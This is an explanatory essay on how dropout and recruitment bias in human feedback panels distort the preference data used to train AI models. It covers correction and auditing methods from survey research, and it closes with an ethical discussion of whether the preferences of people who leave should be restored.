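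Inverse probability weighting then gives steady supporters of flattery a weight of 1.59, switchers 2.05 and steady supporters of candor 2.65. The developer can apply these weights to everything the stayers judged in wave 2, including pairs that no newcomer has seen. The weights correct the results for the other pairs only to the extent that a preference for candor explains who left.

Ratings out of 100, such as PRISM's, have too many possible values for a small table. *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition* (Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same procedure works for continuous data. It rescales a smooth joint distribution of the stayers' scores in both waves, rather than the rows and columns of a table. The rescaling alternates between matching the original panel's wave 1 distribution and matching the newcomers' wave 2 distribution.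 Of the distributions that match both, the procedure converges to the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the stayers' distribution. The same divergence is used as the penalty in RLHF.

In one simulation, about 30% of the panel left, and people with extreme scores were more likely to leave. The true covariance between the two waves' scores was 0.4. With 600 original members and 400 newcomers, estimates based only on the people who stayed were 0.11 too low on average, and raking reduced the error to 0.02.

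The method gave a less clear result on real data from the Understanding America Study, an online panel of about 15,000 people that recruits newcomers several times a year. Franguridi and colleagues studied how scores on a test of numerical skill related to age, education, race, diabetes and depression. Their data included 3,303 people who completed both waves, 904 who completed only the first, and 3,180 newcomers. Among those who completed both waves, people with symptoms of depression scored about 2.2 points lower in the first wave and 2.1 points lower in the second, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Raking shrank these gaps to 1.6 and 0.5 points, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

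Much of that change reflects greater uncertainty. The standard errors for depression almost quadrupled, from about 0.4 to 1.5. The estimated effects of diabetes grew after the correction, but the one that had been statistically significant no longer was. The data from people who stayed in the panel justified less certainty than it had seemed to, but depression and diabetes may still be related to skill with numbers.

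The newcomers also differed from the stayers by more than dropout can easily explain. About 51% of them reported at least three symptoms of depression, compared with 26% of the stayers. Only 21% of the original members had left, which could shift a percentage by at most 21 points. The rest of the gap probably reflects a change in recruitment or in the population, which raking would wrongly treat as dropout.

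### Rotating panels

A developer can recruit new people before losses become heavy. In a rotating panel, groups of people join at staggered dates, so one group gives its first answers while older groups give later ones. If the organisers select every group at random and ask all groups the same questions, each new group acts as a refreshment sample for the older ones. The General Social Survey has used this design, as has the Survey of Income and Program Participation, an American government survey.

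A feedback panel of 1,200 people could admit 100 new members each month and release them after a year. These planned departures are not selective, because they depend only on when each member joined. People can still quit early, but comparing the remaining members with the next month's newcomers would help to show whether losing those people matters. The drawback is that the panel loses its most experienced annotators every month.

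### When veterans and newcomers disagree

A gap between veterans and newcomers can come from who left or from what participation did to those who stayed. It splits into two parts:

gap = (veterans' answers − answers they would give as newcomers) + (answers they would give as newcomers − everyone's answers as newcomers)

The first bracket is the effect of panel conditioning and the second is the effect of attrition. The total is easy to measure, but its parts are hard to measure because nobody can observe how a veteran would have answered without taking part in earlier waves.

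Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2011), in *Nonparametric Tests of Panel Conditioning and Attrition Bias*, asked how far the effects of conditioning and attrition can be separated. Without assumptions beyond the design of the sample, each effect can be estimated only as a range. The table applies this reasoning to the example and leaves out random error. In the example, 40% of veterans and 50% of newcomers choose the candid answer, and the people who left could have chosen it anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time.

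| Share of the panel lost | Possible effect of conditioning, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | −15.6 to −4.4 |
| 20% | −22.5 to +2.5 |
| 50% | −60 to +40 |

If only 10% had left, attrition could not explain the whole gap, and participation must have turned some veterans against the candid answer. With 20% dropout, the range of possible participation effects includes zero, and with 50% it is too wide to be of much use to the developer. Conditioning is therefore easier to detect when dropout is low.

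Das and colleagues then developed tests for conditioning that allow for selective dropout. The ranges narrow under further assumptions about who leaves, but the result can depend on which assumption is chosen. If dropout in the example depends only on wave 1 choices, attrition explains 5.8 of the 10 points and conditioning the other 4.2. The additive model and raking attribute all 10 points to attrition because they assume that conditioning has not changed the veterans' answers. A single refreshment sample cannot show which account is right.

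Chance is a third possible explanation for the unexplained 4.2 points. With 500 veterans and 500 newcomers, the typical random error in that figure is about 3 points. Deng and colleagues' simulation had 15,000 people in each data set, which gave it far more power to detect such a difference than most feedback panels would have.

Other designs can help separate the effects. Researchers can randomly assign some members a lighter workload, as Pew did with its questions about news, and attribute later differences to participation. They can also compare veterans only with newcomers who stay for several more waves. Both groups then consist of people willing to stay, so most of the remaining difference should come from experience.

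### What a feedback panel would need

Refreshment samples come from ordinary surveys, where it is easy to ask everyone the same question, but a feedback panel's questions change whenever the model does. If the veterans judged answers from June's model and the newcomers judged answers from July's, a gap between them could reflect the new model's style. Both groups therefore need to judge the same anchor comparisons, which are fixed pairs of answers that the developer shows in every wave, during the same period and with the same instructions. To learn what each group thinks of the latest model, the developer also has to show both groups answers from that version.

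Veterans may remember the anchors or have learned from a supervisor which answer the developer prefers. Adding some pairs that are new to everyone would show whether familiarity affects the gap. Other effects of experience would remain, since veterans bring their habits to new pairs too.

Entrance tests that reward agreement may also remove the people whose absence the refreshment sample should reveal. A developer could collect judgments on the anchors before the test and keep the judgments of those who fail. Their answers can be useful even if they never become regular annotators.

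The comparison also requires the target population to stay the same. If a chatbot's first users were programmers and schoolteachers came later, veterans and newcomers would differ even if nobody had left the panel. The developer could ask newcomers when they began using the chatbot and compare the veterans only with those who could have joined the original panel. Newcomers who started later still belong in a panel meant to represent today's users, but their answers are not evidence about attrition.

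### When the newcomers mislead

A refreshment sample is random only if the people the developer invites take part. Even in the first wave of the AP–Yahoo! poll, 23% of the people approached did not answer. Suppose that people who prefer candor are half as likely as others to accept an invitation to judge chatbot answers. If the population is evenly split, the newcomers would choose the candid answer only 33% of the time. Raking the stayers to match that figure would lower theirs from 40% to 33%, further from the true 50%.

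Newcomers may also resemble the stayers. A vendor that recruits through the same website, at the same pay, for the same work will probably attract the kind of person who tends to stay. If 40% of these newcomers chose the candid answer, the panel would appear unbiased but still be 10 points off. Agreement between veterans and newcomers is therefore weak evidence that the panel is unbiased unless recruitment also reaches people who are likely to leave.

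Some survey panels work hard to reach people who would not volunteer. The AP–Yahoo! poll drew on lists covering 99% of the American population and gave people without internet access a laptop or a device for getting online through their television. The Understanding America Study supplies a tablet and a broadband connection. A developer could recruit a few hundred people a year this way, even if it could not afford to do so for its whole workforce. A small random sample would be more useful for detecting bias than a large group of replacements who were easy to recruit.

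### Can simulated respondents replace recruits?

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, while a language model can simulate thousands of respondents in an afternoon. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested such simulations on a national diet survey and on two questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Some simulations gave a model each person's characteristics, sometimes with a description based on earlier answers. Others first trained the model on survey data.

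On average across the three questions, the simulated results were off by 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the method. (The abstract gives the lower end as 24%, but that figure belongs to a baseline that did not use a language model.) Krsteski and colleagues then corrected the results with real answers from 100 people:

estimate = λ × (average simulated answer) + average of (human answer − λ × simulated answer for the same person)

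The second part measures the model's error on people whose real answers are available. For example, the simulation might give 35% support for the candid answer. If the model predicted 36% support among 100 real people and their actual support was 50%, the corrected estimate with λ = 1 is 35 + (50 − 36), or 49%. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human average.

Choosing λ to minimise random error reduced the average error to between 2.8% and 5.4%. But the chosen values of λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the estimates relied mostly on the human answers. Averaged over the three questions, the simulations made 100 human answers about as informative as 101 to 107, and the best single result was equivalent to 114. That saving is useful in a large survey, but far too small for simulations to replace recruits.

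The correction can also increase the error for some groups. In the diet survey, it raised the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%, although it reduced the error for the other six groups that Krsteski and colleagues reported. When they divided 1,000 human answers between training the model and correcting its results, they got the lowest error by using 200 for training and 800 for correction.

Their 100 people were drawn at random from the group whose average they wanted to estimate. A developer whose feedback panel has lost half its members cannot draw such a sample from those who stayed. If the developer used 100 stayers from the example, the correction would pull the simulation towards 40% and make that wrong figure look scientific. The developer would still need a refreshment sample, though perhaps a slightly smaller one.

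A similar correction can enter training directly. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combined many preference labels from an AI judge with a smaller number from people. In one of their methods, the training loss is

corrected loss = loss with AI labels on all pairs − average of (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels) on pairs that have both

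The method gives the human-labelled pairs different weights if their answers came from a different model. For most tests, Xia and colleagues imitated a poor AI judge by randomly reversing 40% of the labels in a preference data set, then restoring the true labels for 20% of the pairs. They trained small models on the result and had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' answers with reference answers. The figures below come from the setting where the models' writing was least random.

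| Training labels | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed labels, no correction | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| Mixed labels, corrected | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| True labels for every pair | 80.4% | 68.0% |

These are strong results for a fifth of the human labels, but random reversals, like careless clicks, are a milder error than the loss of a group. A further experiment tested a more realistic error by using a small model as the AI judge and a larger one in place of people. The two agreed on 62% of pairs. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when all the labels came from the larger model. Xia and colleagues did not test the correction with human labels from an unrepresentative panel. Because it treats human labels as the truth, it would teach the model that panel's bias.

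In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) propose permanently combining people and language models. Each person would answer only some of the questions in a wave, and a model would fill in the rest. The organisers would rotate the questions so that people eventually answered many of those the model had answered for them, which would expose its mistakes. This could shorten the work and perhaps reduce dropout, but so far the project has tested only recruitment.

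In June 2026 the researchers surveyed 1,201 German residents on Prolific. Only 6% said they used AI to write or choose answers in their work on the platform, which suggests that most answers collected this way still come from people. When asked about joining a panel, 83% said they would probably join an ordinary one and 69% a hybrid one. Those willing to join the hybrid panel were more positive about AI than those who were not (average scores of 3.63 and 3.13). They were also more often men and slightly further to the right politically. These are stated intentions from people who already take online surveys for money, so the gap in the wider population could be larger. A panel that uses simulated respondents to make up for missing people may therefore put off some of the AI sceptics whose real answers it needs to check the simulation.

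## Auditing a panel while it runs

A developer can use weights and new recruits to correct a panel only if someone notices that it needs correcting. An audit is a set of checks that the developer runs at every wave, while it can still reach the people who are leaving and change whom it asks. Survey researchers have tried most of these checks on their own panels, but the case for using them in AI feedback is largely inferred from that work.

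### Setting the target and keeping records

The developer starts by writing down whom the panel should represent, because the same panel can look badly biased or nearly right depending on the target. In the example panel, 46.7% of the remaining members prefer the candid answer. If the target is the population at the first wave, when groups A and B were equally large, that figure is 8.3 points too low. If the target is today's users, and only 30% of them share group A's taste, the true figure is 45% and the panel's figure is 1.7 points too high. A developer that chooses its target after seeing the results can pick one that the panel fits. Writing the target down early prevents this, but doesn't help people whom the definition leaves out.

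The next step is to log invitations, refusals, exits and their reasons, hours worked, and the number of labels each person gives. The reasons matter because they call for different remedies. Alrababah, Casalis and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing attrition in phone-based panel surveys*, describe a panel of 3,003 Syrian refugees in Lebanon. After the first interview, 23% did not take part in the next wave. Of the people who never took part again, 214 had given invalid phone numbers and 211 had incorrect ones. Much of the loss was therefore clerical. The team also collected the numbers of relatives and friends, and in the last wave it reached 27% of respondents on numbers it did not have at the start.

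A feedback panel's log should distinguish resignations, expired contracts and dismissals for failing quality checks. Because some people come back, it also needs a rule for when a silent member counts as gone, such as after four missed weeks. Auditors can use the log to spot sudden waves of departures and see who supplies most of the labels. It is a less reliable record of motives, because an annotator who is sick of flattering answers may tell the vendor only that they have found another job.

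Auditors should then report retention separately for each cohort of people who joined at the same time. A panel that constantly replaces its losses looks full even if most newcomers leave within a month. *Give them a call!* (Palat, Elie and colleagues, 2023) reports that ELIPSS, a French online panel, had lost 21.4% of its 2012 recruits by 2016, but 60.6% of its 2016 recruits by 2020. The panel had stopped supplying tablets in 2019, which may explain part of the difference. Cohorts have to be compared after the same length of time on the panel, because recent recruits have had less time to quit. Even then, retention measures only how many people left.

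### Comparing leavers with stayers

The developer can check whether the losses are selective by comparing the first-wave answers of people who later left with those of people who stayed. In the example panel, the leavers had preferred the candid answer 67.5% of the time and the stayers 46.7%. With 400 leavers and 600 stayers, the typical random error in this 21-point gap is about 3 points, so the gap is clearly not due to chance. In a panel of 50 with the same proportions, the random error would be about 14 points, and the same gap would not be statistically significant by the usual test.

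Small studies can therefore miss a large bias. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed people at a US state transportation department before and after a trial of generative AI. Those who answered only the first survey did not differ significantly from the others in their initial views of AI, and the study concluded that dropout was largely random. But the two groups' ratings of AI's usefulness differed by 0.15 points with a p-value of 0.31, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3. A true gap of 0.4 points, more than half the typical spread between participants, would also fit the data. A developer should report the range of gaps that fit its data, as well as whether the observed gap was statistically significant.

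In *Exploring Indicators of Developers' Sentiment Perceptions in Student Software Projects* (2026), participants could label sentiment in up to four rounds. Those who stopped after one round had given more negative labels in it than those who continued, even after the researchers accounted for late joiners having fewer chances to return. Each additional negative label multiplied the odds of returning by about 0.7, which would lower a 70% chance of returning to 62%. No other characteristic the study tested showed a clear difference. The result is based on only 68 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If harsh raters also left feedback panels sooner, the remaining ratings would become more lenient without anyone changing their standards.

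That adjustment is a simple case of the next step, which is to model who leaves:

log-odds of leaving = a + b × (recorded characteristics) + c × (first-wave answer)

If c is clearly different from zero, people with different tastes leave at different rates even when their other characteristics match, so demographic weights will not be enough. *Crises and Political Polarization* (2022) tested this by checking whether adding the first-wave answer improved the model's fit. Among the political attitudes, it did so only for the belief that government should provide for the elderly, and the study concluded that the answers were missing at random.

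The test does not fully support that conclusion. It can detect people who left because of an opinion they had already expressed, but not those who formed that opinion later. Adding each person's most recent answers, their workload and the model version they were judging would catch more of these cases, but not departures that leave no trace in the records. Resignations and dismissals need separate statistical models because they have different causes, and their effects could cancel out in a combined model.

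### How evenly people stay

The estimated chances of staying can be condensed into a single number. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, proposed the R-indicator, where R stands for representativeness:

R = 1 − 2 × S(p)

Here p is each person's chance of staying, or of responding in a one-off survey, and S(p) is the standard deviation of those chances across the panel. If everyone is equally likely to stay, S(p) is 0 and R is 1. The standard deviation of a set of probabilities cannot exceed one half, so the lowest possible R is 0. In the example panel, half the members had a 40% chance of staying and half had an 80% chance, so S(p) is 0.2 and R is 0.6.

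R also limits how large the bias can be:

largest possible bias = (1 − R) × S(y) / (2 × average chance of staying)

S(y) is the standard deviation of the judgments, which is at most 0.5 for a choice between two answers. The limit on the example panel's bias is 0.4 × 0.5 / (2 × 0.6), or 16.7 points, twice the actual bias of 8.3. The bias would reach the limit only if taste and the chance of staying were perfectly correlated.

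The indicator is limited by what the developer has recorded, because p has to be estimated from those records. If the developer knows only people's ages, and groups A and B have the same mix of ages, the estimated R will be 1 and the estimated limit on the bias will be zero. Schouten and colleagues therefore insist that reports of R list the characteristics used to estimate it, and that comparisons between surveys use the same list. They also warn that small samples make R too high. With ten people, no characteristic will predict dropout clearly enough to enter the model, so R will be 1.

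The original indicator requires data on the characteristics of everyone invited, which a developer often lacks for people who ignored an advertisement. In webinar slides, Shlomo (2025) presents later versions that instead compare respondents with totals from a census or a large random survey. These can detect gaps in recruitment as well as dropout, but only in characteristics that the census or survey also measured.

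R can fall while the response rate rises. Schouten and colleagues show this with a 1998 Dutch survey. Government registers held some facts about everyone in the sample, including those who never answered.

| | After one month | After two months | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 47.2% | 59.7% | 100% |
| Receives a social allowance | 10.5% | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| Has a parent born abroad | 12.9% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

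The second month of interviewing brought in many more people, but they resembled those who had already answered, so both errors grew slightly. R fell with each additional attempt to reach people.

Response rates are a poor guide to bias in other surveys too. The US National Academies cite a compilation of 59 specialised studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. *An empirical examination of the relationship between nonresponse rate and nonresponse bias* cautions that most studies of this link have methodological weaknesses, so its strength is uncertain. Even a panel that retains 80% of its members can be biased. If it keeps 60% of group A and all of group B, measured support for candor is 48.8% instead of 55%.

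### Repeating comparisons and retraining the model

Anchor comparisons help separate changes in membership from changes in judgment. Suppose support for the candid answer on one anchor falls from 55% in January to 46.7% in December. The developer can look up how the 600 people who judged it in December had judged it in January. If 46.7% of them chose the candid answer in January too, departures account for the whole drop. If 55% of them did, the drop comes from people who stayed on the panel and changed their answers.

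Auditors can also compare veterans only with newcomers who stay. According to *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (2026), that comparison can still be biased if the kind of person who stays changes from one group to the next. This is a real risk in a feedback panel because each cohort may give feedback on a different model.

Anchors use old answers, so they can't detect a disagreement that only the latest model's answers provoke. A developer needs to add new anchors regularly and keep the old ones long enough for the two sets to overlap.

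The developer next checks whether these changes in the panel affect the model by training several copies of the reward model on the same judgments, varying how much each person counts. The table shows what would happen with the example panel if the 400 remaining members of group B gave three labels each and the 200 members of group A gave one each.

| Version of the training data | Preference for the candid answer | Its lead in the reward model's scores |
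|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 37% | −0.53 |
| Half of the heavy contributors removed at random | 42.5% | −0.30 |
| Every person counts equally | 46.7% | −0.13 |
| Each group weighted to its original share | 55% | +0.20 |

Only the last version favors the candid answer. On real data, the developer would have each copy choose the better answer in thousands of new pairs and count how often the copies disagree. Two copies trained on identical data can still disagree by chance, and removing heavy contributors leaves less data to train on. A fair comparison therefore includes a copy retrained on the full data and one trained after removing the same number of labels at random.

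This check can show that a model depends on a few people or on a particular choice of weights. If all the copies agree, that is reassuring about the people on the panel, but it isn't evidence about tastes that have disappeared from it. If the copies disagree, the check doesn't show which one is right.

### What the remaining judgments cannot settle

All these checks rely on records of some kind, and the developer can also ask what follows if it knows nothing about the leavers' present views. The answer is a worst-case range:

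lowest = share remaining × stayers' preference

highest = lowest + share lost

For the example panel, the range runs from 28% (0.6 × 46.7%) to 68%, so either answer could be the one most of the original panel prefers. Only new judgments from leavers, or assumptions about them, can narrow this range. Asking the same 600 people more questions would not.

| Assumption about how often leavers prefer candor | Possible preference in the whole panel | Majority answer |
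|---|---|---|
| None | 28% to 68% | Unknown |
| Between 30% and 70% of the time | 40% to 56% | Unknown |
| At least as often as stayers | 46.7% to 68% | Unknown |
| Within 10 points of stayers | 42.7% to 50.7% | Unknown |
| Within 5 points of stayers | 44.7% to 48.7% | Flattering |
| Within 10 points of their own first-wave answers | 51% to 59% | Candid |

The two assumptions that settle the question give opposite answers. Assuming that leavers are within 5 points of stayers produces the narrowest range, which excludes the true figure of 55%. The first-wave answers are better evidence here because they come from the leavers themselves, although people may have changed their minds since.

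The developer can also calculate the tipping point. If more than 55% of the leavers prefer the candid answer, then so does most of the panel, since 28 + 0.4 × 55 = 50. Deciding whether the leavers' support is above or below 55% is easier than estimating it exactly, and people who disagree about the assumptions can see what they disagree about.

Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, applied such bounds to a survey of young Americans. Of the 6,812 people in the sample, 5,556 reported whether they had a job in 1991, and 78.0% of those did. The employment rate for the whole population could therefore have been anywhere from 63.6% to 82.1%, and random error added only about a point at each end. The survey's official weights gave 79.6%. For that figure to be right, 86.7% of the missing people must have had jobs, although other researchers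 had found that people who left the survey were less often employed than those who stayed. Any feedback panel could quickly run the same test by working out what its weights imply about the people who left.

When response rates are very low, the bounds are almost useless on their own. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) examined a presidential poll by the *New York Times* and Siena College that reached 1.4% of the voters it tried to contact. Among the 1,532 respondents, Donald Trump had 54.4% of the two-party vote, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Allowing for any possible views among the nonrespondents changed the estimate to 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Assuming instead that nonrespondents' support for Trump was between 0 and 10 points lower than respondents' gave 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. The bounds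 would be similarly wide for clicks from the tiny share of chatbot users who rate answers.

Dominitz and Manski add that recording people's backgrounds does not narrow the worst-case range unless it supports some assumption about those who didn't answer. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) suggest future research using bounds and tests of different assumptions on AI preference data, where judgments may be missing not at random, but they do not report results.

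### Changing whom the developer asks

In adaptive design, survey researchers change their methods during data collection to suit different people. According to *Science and survey management*, this can involve giving some cases priority, tailoring the approach, or setting rules for when to stop. A feedback panel could match its response to each finding. If one cohort is leaving quickly, the vendor can check that cohort's pay and tasks. If a few people supply most of the labels, the vendor can limit their workload. If leavers and stayers disagree on the anchors, the best response is to get more judgments from the leavers.

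The way a developer follows up with people who have stopped responding affects how representative the feedback is. In 2005, the Dutch statistics office tested two follow-up methods on random samples of 775 households that had refused its labour survey or had not been reached. For one sample, it sent specially trained interviewers with the full questionnaire and let them offer incentives. Schouten and colleagues report that the additional answers made the survey more representative. The other sample got a questionnaire that took one to three minutes, by phone, on paper or online. This made the response less representative overall, because it mostly added people similar to those who had already answered. Making the task easier can therefore raise participation and still increase the imbalance.

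The developer could track down a random sample of 100 of the example panel's 400 leavers and pay them to judge a few anchors and some recent pairs. If all 100 answered and 67.5% chose the candid answer, the estimate for the whole panel would be 55%, with a typical sampling error of about 2 points. If 20 refused and the other 80 split the same way, the worst-case range would be 49.6% to 57.6% before random error, far narrower than 28% to 68%. Inviting all 400 leavers and accepting the first 100 replies would be cheaper, but the people who reply may be those with the fewest complaints.

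### What keeps people on a panel

Preventing departures is usually better than guessing what the leavers would have said. *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging* (Wagner, Leissou and colleagues) reviews the evidence from surveys, including many on younger people. None of it concerns paid annotators, and only part of it comes from experiments.

Experiments have found that paying people raises participation, and that larger incentives raise it more, though each further increase tends to add less. In one set of experiments, cash visible through the window of an envelope improved recruitment but did not improve retention among people who had recently taken part. Reminders generally help too. Text messages in a British panel did not raise the overall response rate, but they did raise it among people under 35 and those who had answered irregularly. Several experiments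 also found that fewer people take part in an online survey when the invitation says it will take longer.

Palat and colleagues tested telephone reminders by randomly assigning 1,919 members of the French panel to receive either emails alone or both emails and calls. The callers phoned only people who had missed a recent survey.

| Surveys missed immediately before | Response with emails | Response with emails and calls |
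|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| One | 45.0% | 62.9% |
| Two | 28.1% | 44.1% |

Each additional response cost about €6. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the calls also influenced who missed a second survey. The experiment covered only six surveys, which is too short a period to show whether calls stop people from leaving the panel permanently. It also did not test whether the additional answers reduced bias.

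Much of the evidence on burden is correlational. In one study that Wagner and colleagues describe, 72% of people who did not find the first interview burdensome answered the second, compared with 52% of those who found it somewhat or very burdensome. People who feel burdened may also be busier or less interested, so making the interview easier might not close the gap. Evidence on shorter tasks is mixed. An app that sent short surveys every two weeks kept more people responding than one that sent full-length surveys every four weeks, but dividing a survey into several parts has produced both more responses and more dropout.

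Developers can predict who is likely to leave and focus their retention efforts on those people. Wagner and colleagues warn that this can waste money on cases that no effort will change. A better target would be people who are likely to leave and whose judgments differ from those of the people who stay. Developers could make the extra effort with a random half of this group to test whether it works.

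Predictable hours, shorter sessions and flexible schedules seem to be the safest measures for annotators, since none of them rewards a particular answer. An hourly wage or a bonus for completing a wave is safer than a bonus per comparison. But even a completion bonus may keep someone on the panel who has stopped paying attention, in which case the developer would gain a label without learning what that person thinks.

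Some methods that work in surveys could distort annotators' judgments. Newsletters usually tell members what a study has found, and annotators who read that the panel values warmth may start rewarding it. In one experiment, a newsletter also widened the gap in participation between women and men. Letting people choose their topics might keep them longer, but if group A moves to coding and group B to personal advice, researchers can no longer compare their tastes on the same questions. Wagner and colleagues cite evidence that a poor test score can deter people from taking part again, so quality-check feedback that tells annotators they disagree with the majority may drive out those with unusual tastes.

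### What surveys and AI developers disclose

Outsiders can judge a panel only from what its organisers publish. According to the blog *Healthcare Economist*, the survey researcher Michael Davern proposed in 2013 that survey organisations release records of how they contacted people and take part in the transparency programme of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. He also recommended that major surveys publish an analysis of nonresponse bias.

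Surveys often fall short of such standards. Alrababah and colleagues reviewed 128 panels that political scientists commissioned and reported on in 13 leading journals between 2005 and 2021. The median panel lasted two months, and about 80% had only one follow-up round. Some papers omitted basic facts, such as the retention rate or the time between waves. Publishing a figure also does not ensure that anyone uses it. Dominitz and Manski note that the *New York Times* mentioned its poll's response rate only near the end of an article whose headline said Trump led in five states.

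Public data sets of AI feedback typically include the prompt, the two answers, the choice and often the time, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. Some also identify the annotators, but not reliably. Most leave out annotators' workloads, breaks and earlier assignments, and many leave out how tasks were allocated. Without a consistent code for each person, outsiders cannot calculate retention, compare leavers with stayers or retrain a model on data that exclude its heaviest contributors. PRISM and Community Alignment are better documented, but they are research data sets, not records from the panels behind leading chatbots.

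A developer could disclose much more without publishing individual records. It could report its target population, retention by cohort, the share of labels from the busiest tenth of annotators, and the number of people it removed for failing checks. It could also report R with the list of characteristics behind it, the gap between leavers and stayers on the anchors, and how often retrained reward models disagree. In a small panel, even these figures could identify people. With about 30 selected workers, as in Anthropic's early project, a cohort might have two or three members. The developer could instead let an outside auditor use the full records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only results for larger groups.

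## Should the preferences of people who leave be restored?

A developer that can correct for dropout still has to decide whether it should. A correction gives more influence to the presumed views of people who are no longer on the panel, some of whom left on purpose. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. The target population does not depend on who stays.
2. The preferences of people who leave still count.
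3. The developer can estimate those preferences well enough.
4. A population average is a fair basis for training.

Each premise is open to objections, many of which also appear in an older debate about people who don't vote. How strong the objections are depends on why someone left. An annotator may quit over low pay, a user may give up on a chatbot because its answers offend them, and a vendor may remove an annotator for failing accuracy checks.

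### Active users or the public

Many people would reject the first premise because they think a product should suit the people who use it. A restaurant does not plan its menu around customers who stopped coming years ago. Saunders (2011) makes a similar point about democracy in *The democratic turnout 'problem'*, suggesting that when a decision affects some people more than others, there may be good reasons to give those most affected more influence. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day has more at stake in how it talks than someone who tried it once.

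However, the developer helps determine who its active users are. In the example panel, the stayers choose the flattering answer 53.3% of the time. If the people who left the panel had instead stopped using the product because it flattered them, the developer could cite the remaining users as proof that people want flattery. The same argument could be used to defend any model that drove away enough of its critics.

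Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers must decide whose views count before they collect any. A vote alone cannot settle the question, because someone must first decide who may vote. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

An AI system can also affect people who never use it. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers, who may prefer to arrive sooner even if that means more pollution for everyone else. In one study he cites, energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on the car's programming. Similarly, when an employer uses a chatbot to screen job applications, the applicants have a great deal at stake but never rate the chatbot's answers.

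The first premise is therefore partly right. A developer can give more weight to people with more at stake, as long as it identifies them by how the model affects them and not by whether they stayed. The preferences of current and recent users may be enough to set the tone of a joke, but a developer has to include applicants' preferences when the model screens applications.

### Leaving as a refusal

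Saunders also gives a reason to reject the second premise. He argues that democracy requires people to have an opportunity to exercise power, but not to use it. By that standard, the developer does not have to restore the preferences of a user who could have rated answers but chose not to.

Some people leave in protest. *Data Leverage* (2020), which examines how the public can put pressure on technology companies, cites research that treats non-participation as a political act. If a developer reconstructs a protester's preferences and trains on them, the protester helps improve the product they are boycotting. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) raises a similar concern about simulating survey answers with language models, since people who deliberately avoid surveys may not consent to the simulation.

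But many people who are absent have not refused to take part. Carlsen Häggrot and Destri (2024), in *Proportional Non-Voter Sortition*, divide non-voters into people whom circumstances kept away, people who stayed away on principle, and people who feel disconnected from politics. In the American figures they cite, being too busy, practical difficulties, and illness or disability together accounted for 44.6% of non-voting, disapproval of the candidates or issues for 12.7%, and lack of interest for 15.7%. An annotator who quits over pay resembles the first group, and an offended user resembles the second. The annotator whom the vendor removed did not choose to leave.

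Carlsen Häggrot and Destri propose giving non-voters seats in parliament in proportion to their number, filled by lot from among them. They would let anyone drawn decline. They admit that this could make the group less representative, but they think respect for people's control over their own lives requires it. A developer that invites back a random sample of people who left a panel could likewise let them refuse.

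Their scheme would also change how political parties behave, because parties would lose seats for every person who stayed at home. In ordinary elections, a party can safely ignore people who are unlikely to vote for anyone. A developer can likewise ignore people who leave its panel, but if it had to count them, it would have more reason not to drive its critics away.

Whether a developer may restore the preferences of people who refuse depends on the method. Reusing someone's old ratings, or having a language model imitate them, uses that person's data, and *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) argues for giving individuals a way to refuse such uses. Post-stratification to census totals needs nothing from the leaver, because it only reweights the remaining members. Leaving the weights alone also affects whose preferences count, because it passes the leaver's share of influence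 to the stayers, who may be the people the leaver disagreed with.

Brennan and Freiman, writing about lotteries for political office, object to treating citizens as tokens of their demographic groups. Their objection also applies to weighting a panel's ratings. If a retired nurse leaves and another retired nurse's ratings are counted twice to compensate, the nurse who left still has not had her say. A developer can use a weighted panel to estimate what a population prefers, but cannot claim that the people who left took part.

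That difference matters most for the annotator who quit over pay. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), which examines AI models of individual people, warns that institutions may prefer simulated people when real participation is slower or more expensive. Weighting creates the same temptation, because a vendor could pay so little that half its annotators leave, then give the rest more weight and report a balanced panel. The better remedy is to offer decent pay and ask those who left again.

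### Are old answers good enough?

The third premise is doubtful because people change their minds. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate their chatbot conversations immediately and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, the participants rated 71 of 182 conversations a second time. Trust ratings changed, mostly downward, and participants said they changed their minds because they had checked other sources or looked at their options again.

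This evidence is thin, because with only eight people and six qualities to rate, one result with a p-value of 0.045 could easily be chance. But it illustrates a weakness of old ratings, since someone who left a panel before acting on the model's advice has recorded only a first impression of that advice.

Even with better data, it could be unclear which preferences to restore. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers people whose preferences change without their having learned anything new, perhaps because they adapted to an addictive environment. Suppose a user preferred candor in January, had grown used to flattery by June, and left in July. The developer could restore the January preference or the June one, and there is no agreed rule for which should count for more. Ghafouri and colleagues also suspect that many labels never expressed a real preference, in which case there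 may be nothing to restore.

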